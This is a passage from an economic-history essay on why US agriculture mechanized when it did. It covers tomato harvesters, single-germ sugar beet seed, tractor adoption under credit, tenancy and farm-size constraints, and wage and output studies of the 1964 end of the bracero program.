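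Hanna and Lorenzen both worked for the University of California, a public institution, so taxpayers bore much of the early cost. Private growers had less reason to pay, because any competitor could plant a new tomato variety once it was available. Blackwelder, a company in Rio Vista, California, then turned the university's design into a commercial machine. The machines halved harvesting costs but displaced thousands of farm workers, most of them Mexican American. In a major lawsuit against the university, critics later objected to its use of public money for research that benefited large growers at the workers' expense.

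Even the finished system still needed workers in the field. The Henry Ford's *FMC Tomato Harvester, 1969* describes a machine that carried 10 to 12 workers, who threw out green and moldy tomatoes and clods of dirt. In 1965, harvesting an acre took about 61 hours of labor with a machine and 113 hours by hand, so the machine saved about 52 hours per acre (h).

Breeders and engineers designed this system for canneries, which crush or cook the fruit soon after it arrives. A bruise costs a cannery little, but it can make a fresh tomato unsellable, so d is much higher for growers who supply shops. Fresh tomatoes also sell better if workers pick each one at the right stage, but a machine that destroys the plant can harvest it only once. Jedele notes in *Mechanizing the Tomato Harvest* that machines now harvest all processed tomatoes, while people can still buy hand-picked ones at farmers' markets.

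### Single-germ sugar beet seed

Sugar beets were hard to mechanize because of a job near the start of the season, thinning the seedlings. A beet "seed" was usually a hard cluster of several seeds, so the seedlings came up tangled together. Beets that grow this close together stay small, so workers with short hoes chopped gaps in each row and then pulled out all but one seedling from each remaining clump. A machine could easily chop gaps at regular intervals, but it could not separate the seedlings in a clump.

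A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much difference the seed made. Suppose each cluster holds three seeds, and each seed has a 60 percent chance of sprouting. The chance that a cluster produces at least two seedlings is

1 − 0.4³ − 3 × 0.6 × 0.4² ≈ 0.65

Workers would have to thin about two-thirds of the clusters that the machine left standing. Single-germ seed contains one seed instead of several, so each spot can have at most one seedling. But 40 percent of the spots would be empty, compared with about 6 percent for the clusters. Growers can compensate by sowing extra seed and thinning the surplus by machine.

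Engineers first tried breaking the clusters into pieces, which left fewer clumps but did not eliminate them. In 1948 the plant breeder V. F. Savitsky found a few beet plants in Oregon that produced single seeds. Breeders crossed this trait into commercial varieties, which growers could buy by the late 1950s. The new varieties removed the part of the job that required precision, so the thinning machine did not have to become more precise.

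### Whether labor scarcity came first

These cases don't by themselves refute the labor-cost explanation. Redesigning a crop or a machine costs money, and people are more willing to spend it if they expect labor to become expensive. A machine may have been unready only because cheap labor gave people little reason to finish it. One check is whether the redesign started before or after workers became scarce.

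The Farmall is the best evidence that engineering was a separate cause. International Harvester was working on it by 1919, shortly after the First World War had drawn many men off farms, so labor may have had some influence at the start. But farm wages, adjusted for inflation, changed little over the following decade, and the company kept going because it wanted to beat the Fordson in row crops, mainly to win a large market that horses still supplied.

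The evidence from cotton is mixed. Rust applied for a patent and the first Texas tests took place in the late 1920s, long before the labor shortages of the Second World War, so inventors did not need a sudden shortage to start, but they did have trouble finishing. Hagen was about to build 20 experimental machines when the stock market crashed in 1929, and International Harvester closed the project. The Wisconsin Historical Society's *Experimental Cotton Harvester*, a note in the company's archive, says economic and social conditions held back the earlier pickers.

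Much of the work on the rest of the cotton system came after labor became scarce. *Labor Markets, Regional Diversity, and Cotton Harvest Mechanization* (Heinicke and Grove 2005) reports that inflation-adjusted pay for picking cotton more than doubled during the war and stayed high afterward. *Lay Down the Shovel and Hoe* (Jerome 2020) describes how planters and officials in the Mississippi Delta then organized to mechanize because so many Black farm workers had left. Congress funded its cotton project the year after the war ended. So cheap labor had probably delayed some of these improvements.

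Rising wages are a weaker explanation for mechanization once the picker was on sale, though. Heinicke and Grove studied twelve states between 1949 and 1964 and found that a 4 percent fall in the cost of machine picking, about the average for the period, was associated with an increase of nearly two percentage points in the share picked by machine. They did not find the expected effect from higher wages. Pickers' pay was falling in most of the states, apparently because machines were reducing the demand for pickers faster than workers were leaving. This makes the separate effect of wages hard to measure, and attempts to correct for this failed.

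Other economists give more weight to labor. Peterson and Kislev (1986), in *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect*, attributed 79 percent of the decline in hand picking to better pay outside farming and 21 percent to cheaper machine harvesting. Grove and Heinicke replied that this comparison left out falling cotton prices and government programs that paid farmers to plant less. They estimated the South and West separately and found that, in both regions, reduced demand for pickers explained more of the decline than reduced supply did.

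For tomatoes, the order of events suggests that growers and scientists were preparing for a shortage. Soundings' *Revolution in the Tomato Industry* traces interest in a machine to the labor shortages of the Second World War, which fits the date of Hanna's idea. Vegetable Growers News' *Decades of development lead to mechanization of agriculture* (2016) cites the economist Wallace Huffman, who says instead that scientists began the work in the 1950s because they expected the bracero program to end. But Hanna and Lorenzen started in 1949, 15 years before the program ended. *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2017) reports that the program grew during those years to supply almost half a million workers a year. Its expected end therefore probably did not start the project, though it may have kept it going.

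The beet seed is harder to classify. Beet growers were among the first employers of braceros in 1942, so they were clearly worried about labor, and engineers were breaking up seed clusters at about the same time. But breeders in the Soviet Union had been looking for single-germ beets since the 1930s, and Savitsky found them in Oregon while American growers could still hire braceros. Labor costs gave breeders a reason to search for the trait but did not determine when they would find it.

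In the four cases, expensive labor encouraged people to pay for redesign, but it took a long time. Tomato growers got a machine within a few years of needing one because Hanna and Lorenzen had started about 15 years earlier. If the university had waited for the bracero program to end, growers would have had no harvester to buy when labor costs rose.

### Choosing a date for feasibility

How long farmers waited depends heavily on the date chosen for technical feasibility. The table compares an early and a late date for each of three machines. The dates for majority use are approximate, and those for the tractor and the cotton picker are interpolations.

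| Machine and majority use | Early date | Wait | Late date | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tractor, half of farms (1951) | Fordson, 1917 | 34 years | Farmall on sale, 1925 | 26 years |
| Tractor, half of draft power (1934) | Fordson, 1917 | 17 years | Farmall on sale, 1925 | 9 years |
| Cotton picker, half of the crop (1960) | Field tests, 1922 | 38 years | Commercial production, 1948 | 12 years |
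| Tomato harvester, most of California's crop (1966) | Field test, about 1959 | 7 years | On sale, 1961 | 5 years |

Farmers seem to have ignored the cotton picker for a generation if its adoption is measured from the early date, but it spread at an ordinary pace after the late one. Most of the 26 years between the two dates went into making the picker and the crop work together, though the Depression and then wartime steel shortages also held up production for several years.

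If researchers use the late date and call a machine ready only when it sells well, the readiness explanation becomes true by definition, because farmers can never be slow to adopt a ready machine. Researchers need a standard that doesn't depend on sales, such as the share of the crop the machine gathers from an ordinary field.

Even with that standard, the result depends on the place. In later tests by the Texas Agricultural Experiment Station, from 1939 to 1945, the stripper gathered an average of 96.4 percent of the cotton at Lubbock but only 89.0 percent at College Station. If the standard is 95 percent, the machine was feasible at Lubbock but not at College Station. A farmer might also accept the cost of the lost cotton if wages were high enough. The difference between the two places is worth about $6.70 an acre, given a yield of 300 pounds an acre and an assumed price of 30 cents a pound.

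A national figure for the speed of diffusion hides these differences. The cotton picker took 11 years to go from 10 to 90 percent adoption in the average western state and nine years in the Southeast, but the western states reached 10 percent around 1951 and the southeastern states around 1960. Nationally, this took 16 years because the period includes the time before the picker was profitable in the Southeast, where yields were low and rain left fewer hours for picking. Griliches had noticed something similar in hybrid corn, which farmers could not adopt until breeders had produced a variety for their area.

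The picker's sellers also underestimated how many farms it would suit. In 1947 International Harvester estimated that it could sell 7,113 machines in total, but by 1963 it had sold more than 24,000. Government experts thought Arkansas farmers could harvest 10 percent of their cotton by machine in 1955, but the actual figure was 25 percent. Yields in the state had risen four times as fast as the experts projected, so the machine was profitable on many farms where it would have lost money a few years earlier.

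## The case that farm size, credit and tenancy held machines back

Several economic historians think farmers often went without tractors that would have saved them money because of the way Americans financed and organized their farms. If they are right, tractor purchases should have risen when loan or tenancy terms changed, even where wages and the tractors themselves stayed the same.

### Credit in the Corn Belt

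In *New Deal Regulation and the Revolution in American Farm Productivity*, the historian Sally Clarke (1991) compared the costs of tractors and horses in the Corn Belt and concluded that nearly twice as many farmers would have saved money by buying a tractor in the 1920s as actually bought one. The share of farmers there who owned a tractor rose from 25 to 40 percent during the Depression, even though farm wages fell sharply, which should have made horses more attractive.

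Clarke's explanation is that a tractor required cash. Horses ate hay and oats that the family grew, so keeping them took more land than money. A tractor owner needed cash for fuel and loan payments every year, whatever the price of corn. Credit terms made this harder. According to Clarke (1992), in *"Innovation" in U.S. Agriculture*, farmers in the 1920s paid about 6 percent interest, and only one farm loan in 12 ran for more than ten years.

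The invented $40,000 harvester shows why the length of a loan matters. On a 400-acre farm it saves $8,000 a year after running costs and crop losses, and its fixed costs are $6,000 a year, so it is worth buying. But with a three-year loan at 5 percent interest, the payments are about $14,700 a year, and the farmer has to find $6,700 a year elsewhere. With an eight-year loan at the same rate, the payments are about $6,200 a year, and the savings cover them from the start.

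Three New Deal programs changed these conditions from 1933. The Agricultural Adjustment Administration paid farmers to grow less of the main cash crops to try to raise prices. The Commodity Credit Corporation made short-term loans on crops, and its loan rate acted as a minimum price. The Farm Credit Administration took over the existing federal loan programs, including the Federal Land Banks, which offered mortgages at 3.5 to 4 percent for 30 to 40 years. Private lenders then improved their terms to compete. Clarke argues that the price floor mattered as well as the cheaper credit, because it made farmers in debt less likely to be ruined by a sudden fall in prices.

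### Did New Deal loans sell tractors?

Better tractors could also explain the rise in ownership. Fishback, Kantor and Sorensen (2005), in *The New Deal and the Diffusion of Tractors in the 1930s*, report that Clarke's break-even size hardly changed over the decade, from 65 acres in 1929 to 59 in 1939, which left a large role for the New Deal in explaining the rise. The economist William White objected that Clarke had too little evidence on how much tractors had improved. Gross found that corn counties caught up with wheat counties in the 1930s, as general-purpose models replaced older ones, which supports White's objection. Cheaper credit and a more useful tractor reached corn farmers in the same decade, so timing alone can't separate their effects.

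Fishback and colleagues tried to measure whether federal farm loans sped up tractor adoption, using data on 3,018 counties. In a simple comparison that accounted for soil, weather, crops and state, counties that received more loans did not add tractors faster. But the loans may have gone to places where farmers were struggling, which would hide a benefit. Fishback and colleagues therefore looked only at differences in lending that they could predict from outside factors, such as a county's location within its state and its representative's committee seats in Congress.

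With this method, each extra dollar of loans per farm resident added about 0.47 percentage points to the growth in tractor numbers over the decade. A difference of $76 per person, which was common between counties, would have added about 36 points. There is reason to doubt that the effect was this large, because the outside factors predicted lending only weakly and the estimate nearly doubled when Fishback and colleagues added farm size and tenancy to the analysis. The direction of the result supports Clarke. Payments for growing less had a smaller effect that was not statistically distinguishable from zero, perhaps because farmers used some of the idle land to grow feed for horses.

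### Cautious farmers

Some farmers may have borrowed little because they did not want the risk, so low borrowing does not prove that lenders were turning them away. *The Yeoman's Portfolio* (Levin and Vidart, 2026) measures this caution from the crops that farmers planted between 1889 and 1929. Crops that earned more on average also had more variable earnings, so in the paper's model a farmer who gave more land to the safer crops was more averse to risk. The census recorded yields only every five or ten years, so the paper uses weather records to estimate yields in between.

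Their measure is the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is zero for someone who cares only about average income. The median county scored 3.23. Under a standard formula, a farmer with that score would give up about 6 percent of income to avoid an even chance of earning 20 percent more or 20 percent less.

Counties with higher risk aversion had fewer tractors. Among counties in the same state, an increase of one standard deviation in risk aversion predicted 0.15 to 0.20 standard deviations fewer tractors per farm five to ten years later, after accounting for farm size, land values and the main type of farming. Counties with higher risk aversion also had fewer trucks and used less commercial fertilizer, but they had about as many horses and mules as other counties, and electric light and running water were not clearly less common there. They were therefore probably not just poorer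 or slower to modernize in general.

This evidence falls short of showing that caution caused farmers to put off buying tractors. Caution was not randomly assigned across counties. The measure of it comes from the crop mix, which also affects how useful a tractor is, and the analysis sorts counties into only four broad types of farming. Farmers who could not get loans might also have planted safer crops, so the measure may partly reflect scarce credit. Levin and Vidart call the evidence "suggestive". Caution also cannot explain the largest regional gap in tractor ownership, because farmers in the Deep South were among the least risk averse in the country but had very few tractors.

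### Tenants who stayed for the harvest

Census figures in Olmstead and Rhode's 2001 study show how far behind the South was. The West North Central region runs from Minnesota and the Dakotas south to Kansas and Missouri. The East South Central region is Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi.

| Share of farms with a tractor | 1930 | 1940 | 1950 | 1959 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West North Central | 26.5% | 44.7% | 71.8% | 88.0% |
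| East South Central | 2.1% | 3.6% | 18.8% | 47.2% |
| United States | 13.5% | 23.1% | 46.9% | 72.3% |

The economic historian Warren Whatley traced the lag to the labor contracts on cotton plantations. Picking cotton took many workers, and a planter far from a city could not count on finding them in the fall. Planters therefore signed up tenants for the whole year and paid them with a share of the crop, which gave them a reason to stay through the harvest. The same tenants were available in spring to plow and weed.

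A tractor could plow the fields but not pick the crop. Suppose it saves 15 hours of work an acre before the harvest, and labor costs 20 cents an hour. A planter who hires by the day saves $3 an acre, but one with year-round tenants saves nothing because he still owes them the same share of the crop. In the break-even formula, h should therefore include only the hours the employer would otherwise have paid for.

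Under these contracts, expensive labor could even slow mechanization. Whatley (1985), in *A History of Mechanization in the Cotton South*, argued that higher labor costs led planters to divide more land into small tenancies, which were hard to mechanize. He also argued that the contracts discouraged inventors from working on machines for single tasks. This implies that planters would buy tractors if their tenants left, as many tenants did in the Mississippi Delta after the flood of 1927.

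Whatley also looked for the farm size above which Southern farmers used tractors. The share of farms with a tractor in 1930 most closely followed the share with at least 260 acres. That is four times Clarke's break-even size for the Corn Belt, and few tenant plots were that large. This pattern is consistent with Whatley's theory, but a correlation between tenancy and a lack of tractors does not show which caused the other.

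The economist Lee Alston thought much of the causation ran from tractors to tenancy. Tractors made hired workers easier to supervise, so planters needed tenants less. Alston also considered tenancy contracts flexible, since landlords could charge tenants for using a tractor or reduce the tenants' share of the crop. Tenants often drove the tractors themselves in the cotton counties of Mississippi and Arkansas that Hoffsomer described in 1950.

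Fishback and colleagues found that tenancy made no clear difference to the growth in tractor numbers during the 1930s, and that counties with more plantations added tractors slightly faster. This counts against a strict version of Whatley's theory, although so few Southern farms had tractors in 1930 that even fast growth left most without one.

*The Rise of the Cotton Industry in California* (1982) attributes the state's faster mechanization of picking, compared with the South, partly to its larger farms and partly to its dry harvest weather. The South would have lacked that weather even under different contracts.

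### Bigger farms and more tractors

Clarke and Whatley treated farm size as fixed and asked whether farms were large enough for a tractor. But Olmstead and Rhode point out that tractors also affected farm size, because many farmers added land after buying one.

To measure how tractor adoption and farm size affected each other, Olmstead and Rhode used data for 48 states in eight years between 1920 and 1959. They estimated one equation for tractor adoption and another for cropland per farm. To separate the two effects, they had to assume that some factors directly affected only one of these variables. For example, they assumed that when a state was settled affected tractor adoption only through farm size.

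The measure of adoption is the odds, meaning the number of farms with a tractor divided by the number without. A 10 percent increase in cropland per farm raised the odds by about 8 percent. In a state where 20 percent of farms had a tractor, an 8 percent rise in the odds would bring the share to a little over 21 percent. Adoption also affected farm size, as a 10 percent rise in the odds increased cropland per farm by a little over 2 percent.

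The two effects reinforce each other. If cheaper tractors raise adoption, farms grow, and larger farms then buy more tractors. With Olmstead and Rhode's coefficients of 0.80 and 0.24, measured in logarithms, the total effect is

1 / (1 − 0.80 × 0.24) ≈ 1.24

times the initial one, so the feedback adds about a quarter.

Farm size helps to explain which farmers bought tractors first, but its growth explains only about 8 percent of the rise in the log odds between 1920 and 1960. The fall in tractor and fuel prices relative to wages explains another 22 percent, although the estimates behind that figure are imprecise. Most of the remainder is a general increase over time that Olmstead and Rhode attribute to influences such as better tractors and the spread of information.

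Farm size may also have mattered because of how families used their own labor. The Russian economist A. V. Chayanov observed that peasant families struggled to hire help at the busiest times of year. Olmstead and Rhode apply this to the American North, where a family on a small farm had to feed its members whether they worked or not, so a tractor that saved their time did not save much money. A larger farm had to hire scarce outside workers, so a tractor could save it their wages. Even if a tractor cost more per acre than horses, it could raise a family's income by allowing the family to farm more land.

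### Cheap horses and old horses

Horses became cheaper as tractors spread. Tractor prices fell steeply in the 1910s and early 1920s, but the inflation-adjusted price of a grown horse also fell by more than half between 1915 and 1925. As tractors replaced horses, land that had grown feed could produce crops for sale, which lowered crop prices and therefore the cost of feeding the remaining horses. This helps explain why many studies found little difference in cost between horses and tractors.

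The same process slowed tractor adoption in places with hardly any tractors. In the East South Central states, horse prices fell by half between 1920 and 1925, when only 1.3 percent of farms had a tractor. Caterpillar dealers in California shipped the horses they took in trade to the South to keep them off the local market.

Horse breeders anticipated falling demand for work animals. Olmstead and Rhode compared the price of a grown horse with the cost of raising one, a ratio equivalent to Tobin's q in finance. A lasting 10 percent fall in the ratio reduced the number of colts relative to horses by roughly 7 to 9 percent. By 1931 breeders were producing about half the colts needed to keep the number of working animals steady. The average age of horses and mules rose from about nine years in 1923 to more than 12 in 1935.

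From the mid-1920s, horses made up only 15 to 30 percent of the new power capacity farmers added each year, except in the worst years of the Depression. By this measure, tractors had overtaken horses about 25 years before half of American farms had a tractor. But farms still had their old horses. If horses work for 15 years and their ages are evenly spread, half will still be working seven or eight years after breeding stops.

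A farmer with healthy horses had little reason to rush to buy a tractor. The horses would not sell for much, so a tractor saved money only if it cost less than their feed and care. Some of the farmers who, by Clarke's calculation, should have bought a tractor in the 1920s may have been sensibly waiting for their horses to wear out.

### Tractors for hire

Small farms could also use a tractor without buying one, because some tractor owners plowed other people's land for a fee. This custom work made up about 44 percent of gasoline tractor plowing in the western United States and Canada between 1905 and 1909. Studies from 1915 to 1922 found that at least 40 percent of tractors did some custom work. Owners with small farms were the most likely to offer it.

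In 1940 about a quarter of American farms had no tractor, horse or mule, a higher share than in the 1920s. Olmstead and Rhode think many of them relied on contractors. Some probably had little field work to do, since the farms with the smallest output were the most likely to lack their own power.

Custom hire therefore made farm size a much smaller barrier, but did not remove it. As with shared reapers, neighbors tended to need the machine in the same few weeks. Hiring a machine also did not help a planter whose tenants were already there to plow.

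Manuelli and Seshadri's model, in which anyone can rent a tractor freely, is compatible with much of this evidence. The census counted farms that had tractors, so ownership would rise with farm size even if every small farm hired one. The model also includes falling horse prices. The link to risk aversion, if it is causal, is harder to reconcile with the model, because a farmer who can hire a tractor by the acre risks very little. If longer loans increased tractor use, that would also be hard to explain, since nobody in the model needs to borrow to use a tractor.

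The South is the hardest case for the model. The model has one representative farmer, who pays the same wage for every hour of work, so it can't include planters who paid nothing for an extra hour of plowing. It can reproduce the total number of tractors in the country without explaining why a farm in Kansas or Iowa was so much more likely to have one in 1940 than a farm in Mississippi.

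## What happened when the United States ended the bracero program

Wages, machines and crops often changed together, so the history of the reaper or the tractor can't show exactly how much labor costs mattered. The end of the bracero program comes closer to an experiment. On December 31, 1964, the US government ended the agreement that let farmers hire Mexican guest workers, mainly to raise the pay of American farm workers. Growers could buy machines to replace the missing workers for some crops but not for others.

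### Twenty-two years of guest workers

Mexicans had worked on farms in the Southwest since the late nineteenth century, but from 1929 the US government restricted their entry and deported many already in the country. The bracero agreements loosened these restrictions from 1942. Growers paid for the workers' wages, housing and transport themselves, with no subsidy under the agreements. According to Clemens and colleagues, some braceros at first worked on railroads and in mines, but after the Second World War nearly all of them worked on farms, usually on contracts of six weeks to six months.

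At the program's peak in the mid-1950s, almost half a million braceros came each year. Growers adapted by planting more of the crops that depended on cheap hand labor, according to the Wilson Center's *Mexican Braceros and US Farm Workers*.

Critics said braceros held down the pay of American workers and took their jobs. Labor Secretary James Mitchell appointed a commission to investigate, and in 1959 it agreed with the critics. The commission relied largely on anecdotes about employers who paid braceros less than the required wage, and it ignored the wage statistics that the Department of Agriculture had collected for years. Rufus von KleinSmid, the senior commissioner and the only academic on the commission, had helped found a society of eugenicists that wanted to block Mexican immigration.

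President Kennedy cited the findings in October 1961, when he reluctantly signed a two-year extension of the program. In March 1962 his administration sharply raised the wage that growers had to pay braceros, and the Johnson administration ended the program at the close of 1964. The number of braceros had already been falling for years. About 190,000 came in 1963, 179,000 in 1964 and 20,000 in 1965.

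Supporters of the program told Congress that ending it would make ketchup a luxury, according to *Can U.S. Farm Workers Be Replaced by Machines?*, a 2024 report by the agricultural economist Philip Martin for the Center for Immigration Studies, a think tank that favors less immigration. Willard Wirtz, who was Labor Secretary when the program ended, later said that the change had created tens of thousands of jobs for Americans. A few economists expected neither outcome, including Lamar Jones and James Christian, who predicted in 1965 that mechanization would cancel out almost any effect on wages.

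### Comparing states by their use of braceros

Wirtz cited as evidence a rise in farm employment in three states that had used braceros. But employment might have risen there anyway, and nobody had compiled the number of braceros in each state, which would have allowed a comparison with states that never had any. Clemens and colleagues found the numbers in government archives, among the results of a monthly farm survey.

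They measured each state's exposure as the Mexican share of its seasonal hired farm workers, averaged over the months of 1955. New Mexico had the highest share, at 61 percent, followed by Nebraska, Arizona, Texas, California and South Dakota, all above 20 percent. (The paper's text lists Arkansas instead of Nebraska, but its data put Arkansas at 8 percent.) The average state in this group lost about a third of its seasonal workers when the program ended. Another 17 states had some braceros, usually 3 or 4 percent of the seasonal workforce, and 23 had none.

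If braceros had been holding down wages, pay should have risen faster after 1964 in the states that lost more of them. The test for this has the form

wage in state s at time t = state effect + time effect + γ × (exposure of s) × (1 after 1964, 0 before)

The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, such as California's higher pay, and the time effect accounts for whatever happened to the whole country in a given quarter. γ then measures how much more wages changed in exposed states than elsewhere. The method assumes that farm wages across states would have moved in parallel if the program had continued.

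### Why wages might not rise when workers leave

In the model that Clemens and colleagues use, losing a third of the workers need not raise wages if growers are already using two methods side by side, an older one that takes many workers and a newer one that takes few.

An invented example shows why. A district has 1,000 acres of a crop. Picking 100 acres takes 10 workers by hand or 4 with a machine. With 85 workers, the district can pick 750 acres by hand and 250 by machine. If 30 workers leave, the remaining 55 can pick 250 acres by hand and 750 by machine. The district still harvests the whole crop and employs everyone who stayed.

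The wage doesn't change either. Growers use both methods only if the two cost about the same, which happens at only one wage. If pay rose above that wage, every grower would switch to machines, the district would need only 40 workers, and the other 15 would compete for work until pay fell back. Pay can rise permanently only once every field is picked by machine and the district has fewer than 40 workers.

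Growers who have no machine can plant another crop or leave the land idle. Wages can rise only until one of those choices becomes more profitable than the original crop. After that, losing more workers reduces output instead of raising pay.

In the model, all growers of a crop in one place are alike. If farms differ in size, as they do in Pomfret's account of the reaper, wages would have to rise a little more to make the machine worthwhile for each group of smaller farms. A completely flat wage is therefore an extreme case. Still, the model shows that labor scarcity can cause mechanization without raising wages much, because the machines prevent the increase that would otherwise occur.

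To see how large that rise would have been, Clemens and colleagues used estimates for postwar American farming, in which labor received 39 percent of farm income, capital 54 percent, and land and materials 7 percent. They set the elasticity of substitution at 1.6. If farmers could change nothing, losing a share x of the workforce would raise wages by about

(0.54 × 0.39/0.46 + 0.07/0.46) / 1.6 × x ≈ 0.4x

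where 0.46 is the combined share of labor, land and materials. In a typical high-bracero state, where x was about 0.3, wages would rise by 12 percent. If farmers could buy more equipment of the kind they already used, the first term in the brackets would disappear and the rise would be about 3 percent. If they could also switch to a new method or a different crop, wages would not rise at all.

### Pay and jobs after 1964

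Farm wages rose about 14 percent from 1964 to 1969 in states that had used braceros, whether many or few, but about 21 percent in states that had used none, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *The Effects of Excluding Low-Skill Foreign Workers* (2017).

| What farmers could change | Predicted effect on wages in a typical high-bracero state | Consistent with the data? |
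|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 percent rise | No |
| Amount of equipment | 3 percent rise | No |
| Equipment, methods and crops | No change | Yes |

In the September 2017 version of the paper, the main estimate for hourly wages implies that pay in a typical high-bracero state ended up about 2.5 percent lower than if the program had continued. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 6 percent to a rise of a little over 1 percent. Clemens and colleagues ran the test four ways, using hourly and daily wages over a long and a short period, and none of the margins of error includes a rise of more than about 2 percent. The main estimate in a January 2017 draft was about half as large. In the article they published in 2018, Clemens and colleagues again could not reject an effect of zero.

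The states without braceros included most of the South, where farm pay was low. A federal minimum wage for some farm workers took effect in the late 1960s and may have raised pay there. But the result barely changes when the comparison includes only states that had used braceros. It also holds if the analysis dates the policy change to 1962, when braceros became more expensive, instead of 1965.

The effect on jobs is much less certain. Seasonal employment of domestic workers fell by an estimated 9 percent in a typical high-bracero state, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about a third to a rise of 23 percent. Even a 23 percent rise would have replaced only about half of the braceros, so Americans probably did not take over all of the braceros' jobs, though they may have taken over many. Officials at the Department of Agriculture wrote in 1967 that neither growers nor state employment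 offices had managed to recruit enough people to replace the braceros.

State averages could also hide higher pay in particular crops. Cotton used five times as much labor as tomatoes in 1964, and 14 times as much as lettuce, so a large raise for lettuce cutters would hardly affect the average for all farm workers. Philip Martin argues in a report for the Center for Immigration Studies that ending the program did raise labor costs. He notes that the United Farm Workers union won a 40 percent raise in 1966, which took the pay of table grape harvesters from $1.25 to $1.75 an hour. The loss of the braceros may have strengthened the union's position, but one contract isn't enough to tell how much of the raise came from that loss. Farm wages in California rose at almost the same rate as the national average in 1965 and 1966.

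### Tomatoes in California and Ohio

Tomato picking employed more braceros than any other farm job in the early 1960s. The tomato harvester was already on sale, but California growers hardly used it until the program ended. Machines picked about 1 percent of the state's processing tomatoes in 1963, 20 percent in 1965, 70 percent in 1966 and 95 percent in 1968.

Ohio also grew tomatoes and kept yearly records of how many were picked by machine. It had 74 braceros in the busiest month of 1956, 64 in 1957 and none in any other year, so the end of the program did not directly affect its growers. Clemens and colleagues found no jump in machine picking there comparable to California's in size or timing. If growers had simply been waiting for a better harvester, adoption should have accelerated in both states. But the comparison covers only two states, and the harvester may have suited California's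 large fields and dry summers better than Ohio's.

Higher labor costs alone had not made growers switch to machines. The government raised braceros' wages in March 1962, but machines still picked only 1 percent of the California crop in 1963. The harvester was new, and growers could still get braceros if they paid more. They may also have expected Congress to keep extending the program, as it had before. Philip Martin writes that the program's end surprised farmers even though Congress had been debating it for years.

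Votes in Congress suggest that growers did not stop defending the program in anticipation of the harvester, so the machine probably did not help to end the program. Support fell sharply in 1963, but only among members from states that did not rely on braceros. Members from the states that used the most braceros supported the program to the end.

Besides growers buying harvesters, canneries had to start accepting tomatoes in 12.5-ton truckloads instead of 50-pound boxes, according to the Center for Immigration Studies. At recent prices of about $80 a ton, a box is worth $2 and a truckload $1,000, so a grower has much more reason to contest a rejected truckload than a rejected box. The government set up stations that graded random samples from each load, which settled a dispute that might have slowed mechanization.

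Within a few years, tomato growing also shifted from thousands of farmers growing a few acres each to hundreds of farmers growing hundreds of acres each. Most of the original growers planted too few acres for a harvester to break even, so much of the rapid adoption came from a change in who grew tomatoes.

The net effect on employment is hard to calculate because the harvester also created jobs. Choices' *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce* notes that canneries and other parts of the industry needed more workers as the machines spread. It also cites a 1970 estimate by Andrew Schmitz and David Seckler that the gross social gains from developing the harvester were around 1,000 percent, well above the possible losses to displaced workers and small farms. Consumers gained from cheaper tomatoes, but those workers and farmers still bore the losses.

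### Cotton and sugar beets

The end of the program can explain only a small part of the mechanization of cotton. Machines already picked 78 percent of the American crop in 1964, and foreign workers supplied less than 4 percent of the labor. But Clemens and colleagues found that after 1964, machine picking increased more in states that had relied more on braceros.

They also found that, while the program was running, states tended to mechanize more in years when they had fewer braceros. This could mean that growers bought machines because they couldn't get workers, or that they hired fewer workers because they had bought machines. A case from the Lower Rio Grande Valley of Texas supports the first reading. According to a 1963 history by McBride, growers there turned to mechanical harvesters after Secretary Mitchell restricted their use of braceros.

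Sugar beet growers had harvested by machine since the early 1950s, but in 1964 only about 40 percent of farms used machines for thinning and weeding. That year, the president of the American Society of Sugar Beet Technologists told members that the coming loss of braceros was forcing faster mechanization.

States with more braceros mechanized thinning and weeding faster, but the evidence is limited. It consists of 48 observations from 12 states between 1960 and 1965, so it covers only one season after the program ended. The paper's cited source was published in 1963, so the 1965 figures may have been projections. A before-and-after comparison would also miss part of the response if growers had started preparing before 1965, as the society's president urged them to.

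### Crops that had no machine

Growers of lettuce, celery, asparagus, strawberries and cucumbers lost their braceros when tomato growers did, but had no comparable machine to buy. Clemens and colleagues set each state's 1964 output of each crop at 100 and compared how output later changed in more and less exposed states. The table shows their results alongside the share of each crop's labor that foreign workers, nearly all of them Mexican, supplied in 1964.

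| Crop | Foreign share of labor, 1964 | Machine for the main hand job in 1964 | Output in exposed states after 1964, relative to other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | 26% | Yes, for processing tomatoes | Small, brief fall |
| Cotton | 4% | Yes | Small, brief fall |
| Sugar beets | 20% | Partly | Larger and longer fall |
| Lettuce | 55% | No | Large, lasting fall |
| Celery | 32% | No | Large, lasting fall |
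| Cucumbers for pickling | 27% | No | Large, lasting fall |
| Asparagus | 19% | No | Large, lasting fall |
| Strawberries | 14% | No | Large, lasting fall |
| Citrus | 22% | No | Fall began after 1962 |

Whether growers had a harvesting machine seems to explain this pattern better than how much they depended on braceros. Tomato growers relied on braceros more than asparagus or strawberry growers did, but they had a machine, and tomato output recovered quickly. A sudden loss of workers could persuade growers to buy a harvester that already existed, but lettuce growers still had none to buy a few years later.

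These declines are relative, so they don't show that Americans grew less lettuce or celery overall. Some production may have moved to states that had never used braceros. Growers who stayed with these crops also found smaller ways to save labor. Lettuce growers, for example, used more packing machinery and told their crews to be less selective about which heads they cut.

Citrus fits the explanation less well because its relative decline started two years before the program ended. The higher bracero wage of 1962 may have contributed to the decline, but the final loss of workers can't have started it.

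The lack of a machine for a crop could be temporary, as it was for cucumbers. *Melons, pickles and post-Bracero employer response* (2017), a Working Immigrants blog post on older research, describes J. D. Mason's study of Michigan's pickle industry. Growers there planted fewer acres in 1965 and 1966, then expanded again as mechanical pickle harvesters came into wider use. Braceros had been only about 3 percent of Michigan's seasonal farm workers in 1955, so its growers had a smaller share of their workers to replace than California's growers did.

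The same post summarizes estimates by the economist Donald Wise for winter melons in California, another crop without a machine. Wise estimated that without braceros, growers would plant 26 percent fewer acres and pay workers 67 percent more. They would employ two and a half times as many domestic workers but 22 percent fewer workers in total. The price of melons would rise by only 6 percent.

Wise's figures agree with Clemens and colleagues' on output but not on wages. Clemens and colleagues point out that Wise's figures come from a simulation, not from measurements of what happened after 1964. Still, melon pickers could have received a large raise while a state's average farm wage stayed flat, because melons used less than 4 percent as much labor as cotton. The state data are therefore stronger evidence that ending the program didn't help farm workers in general than that it didn't help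 any of them.

### Replacement workers and other doubts

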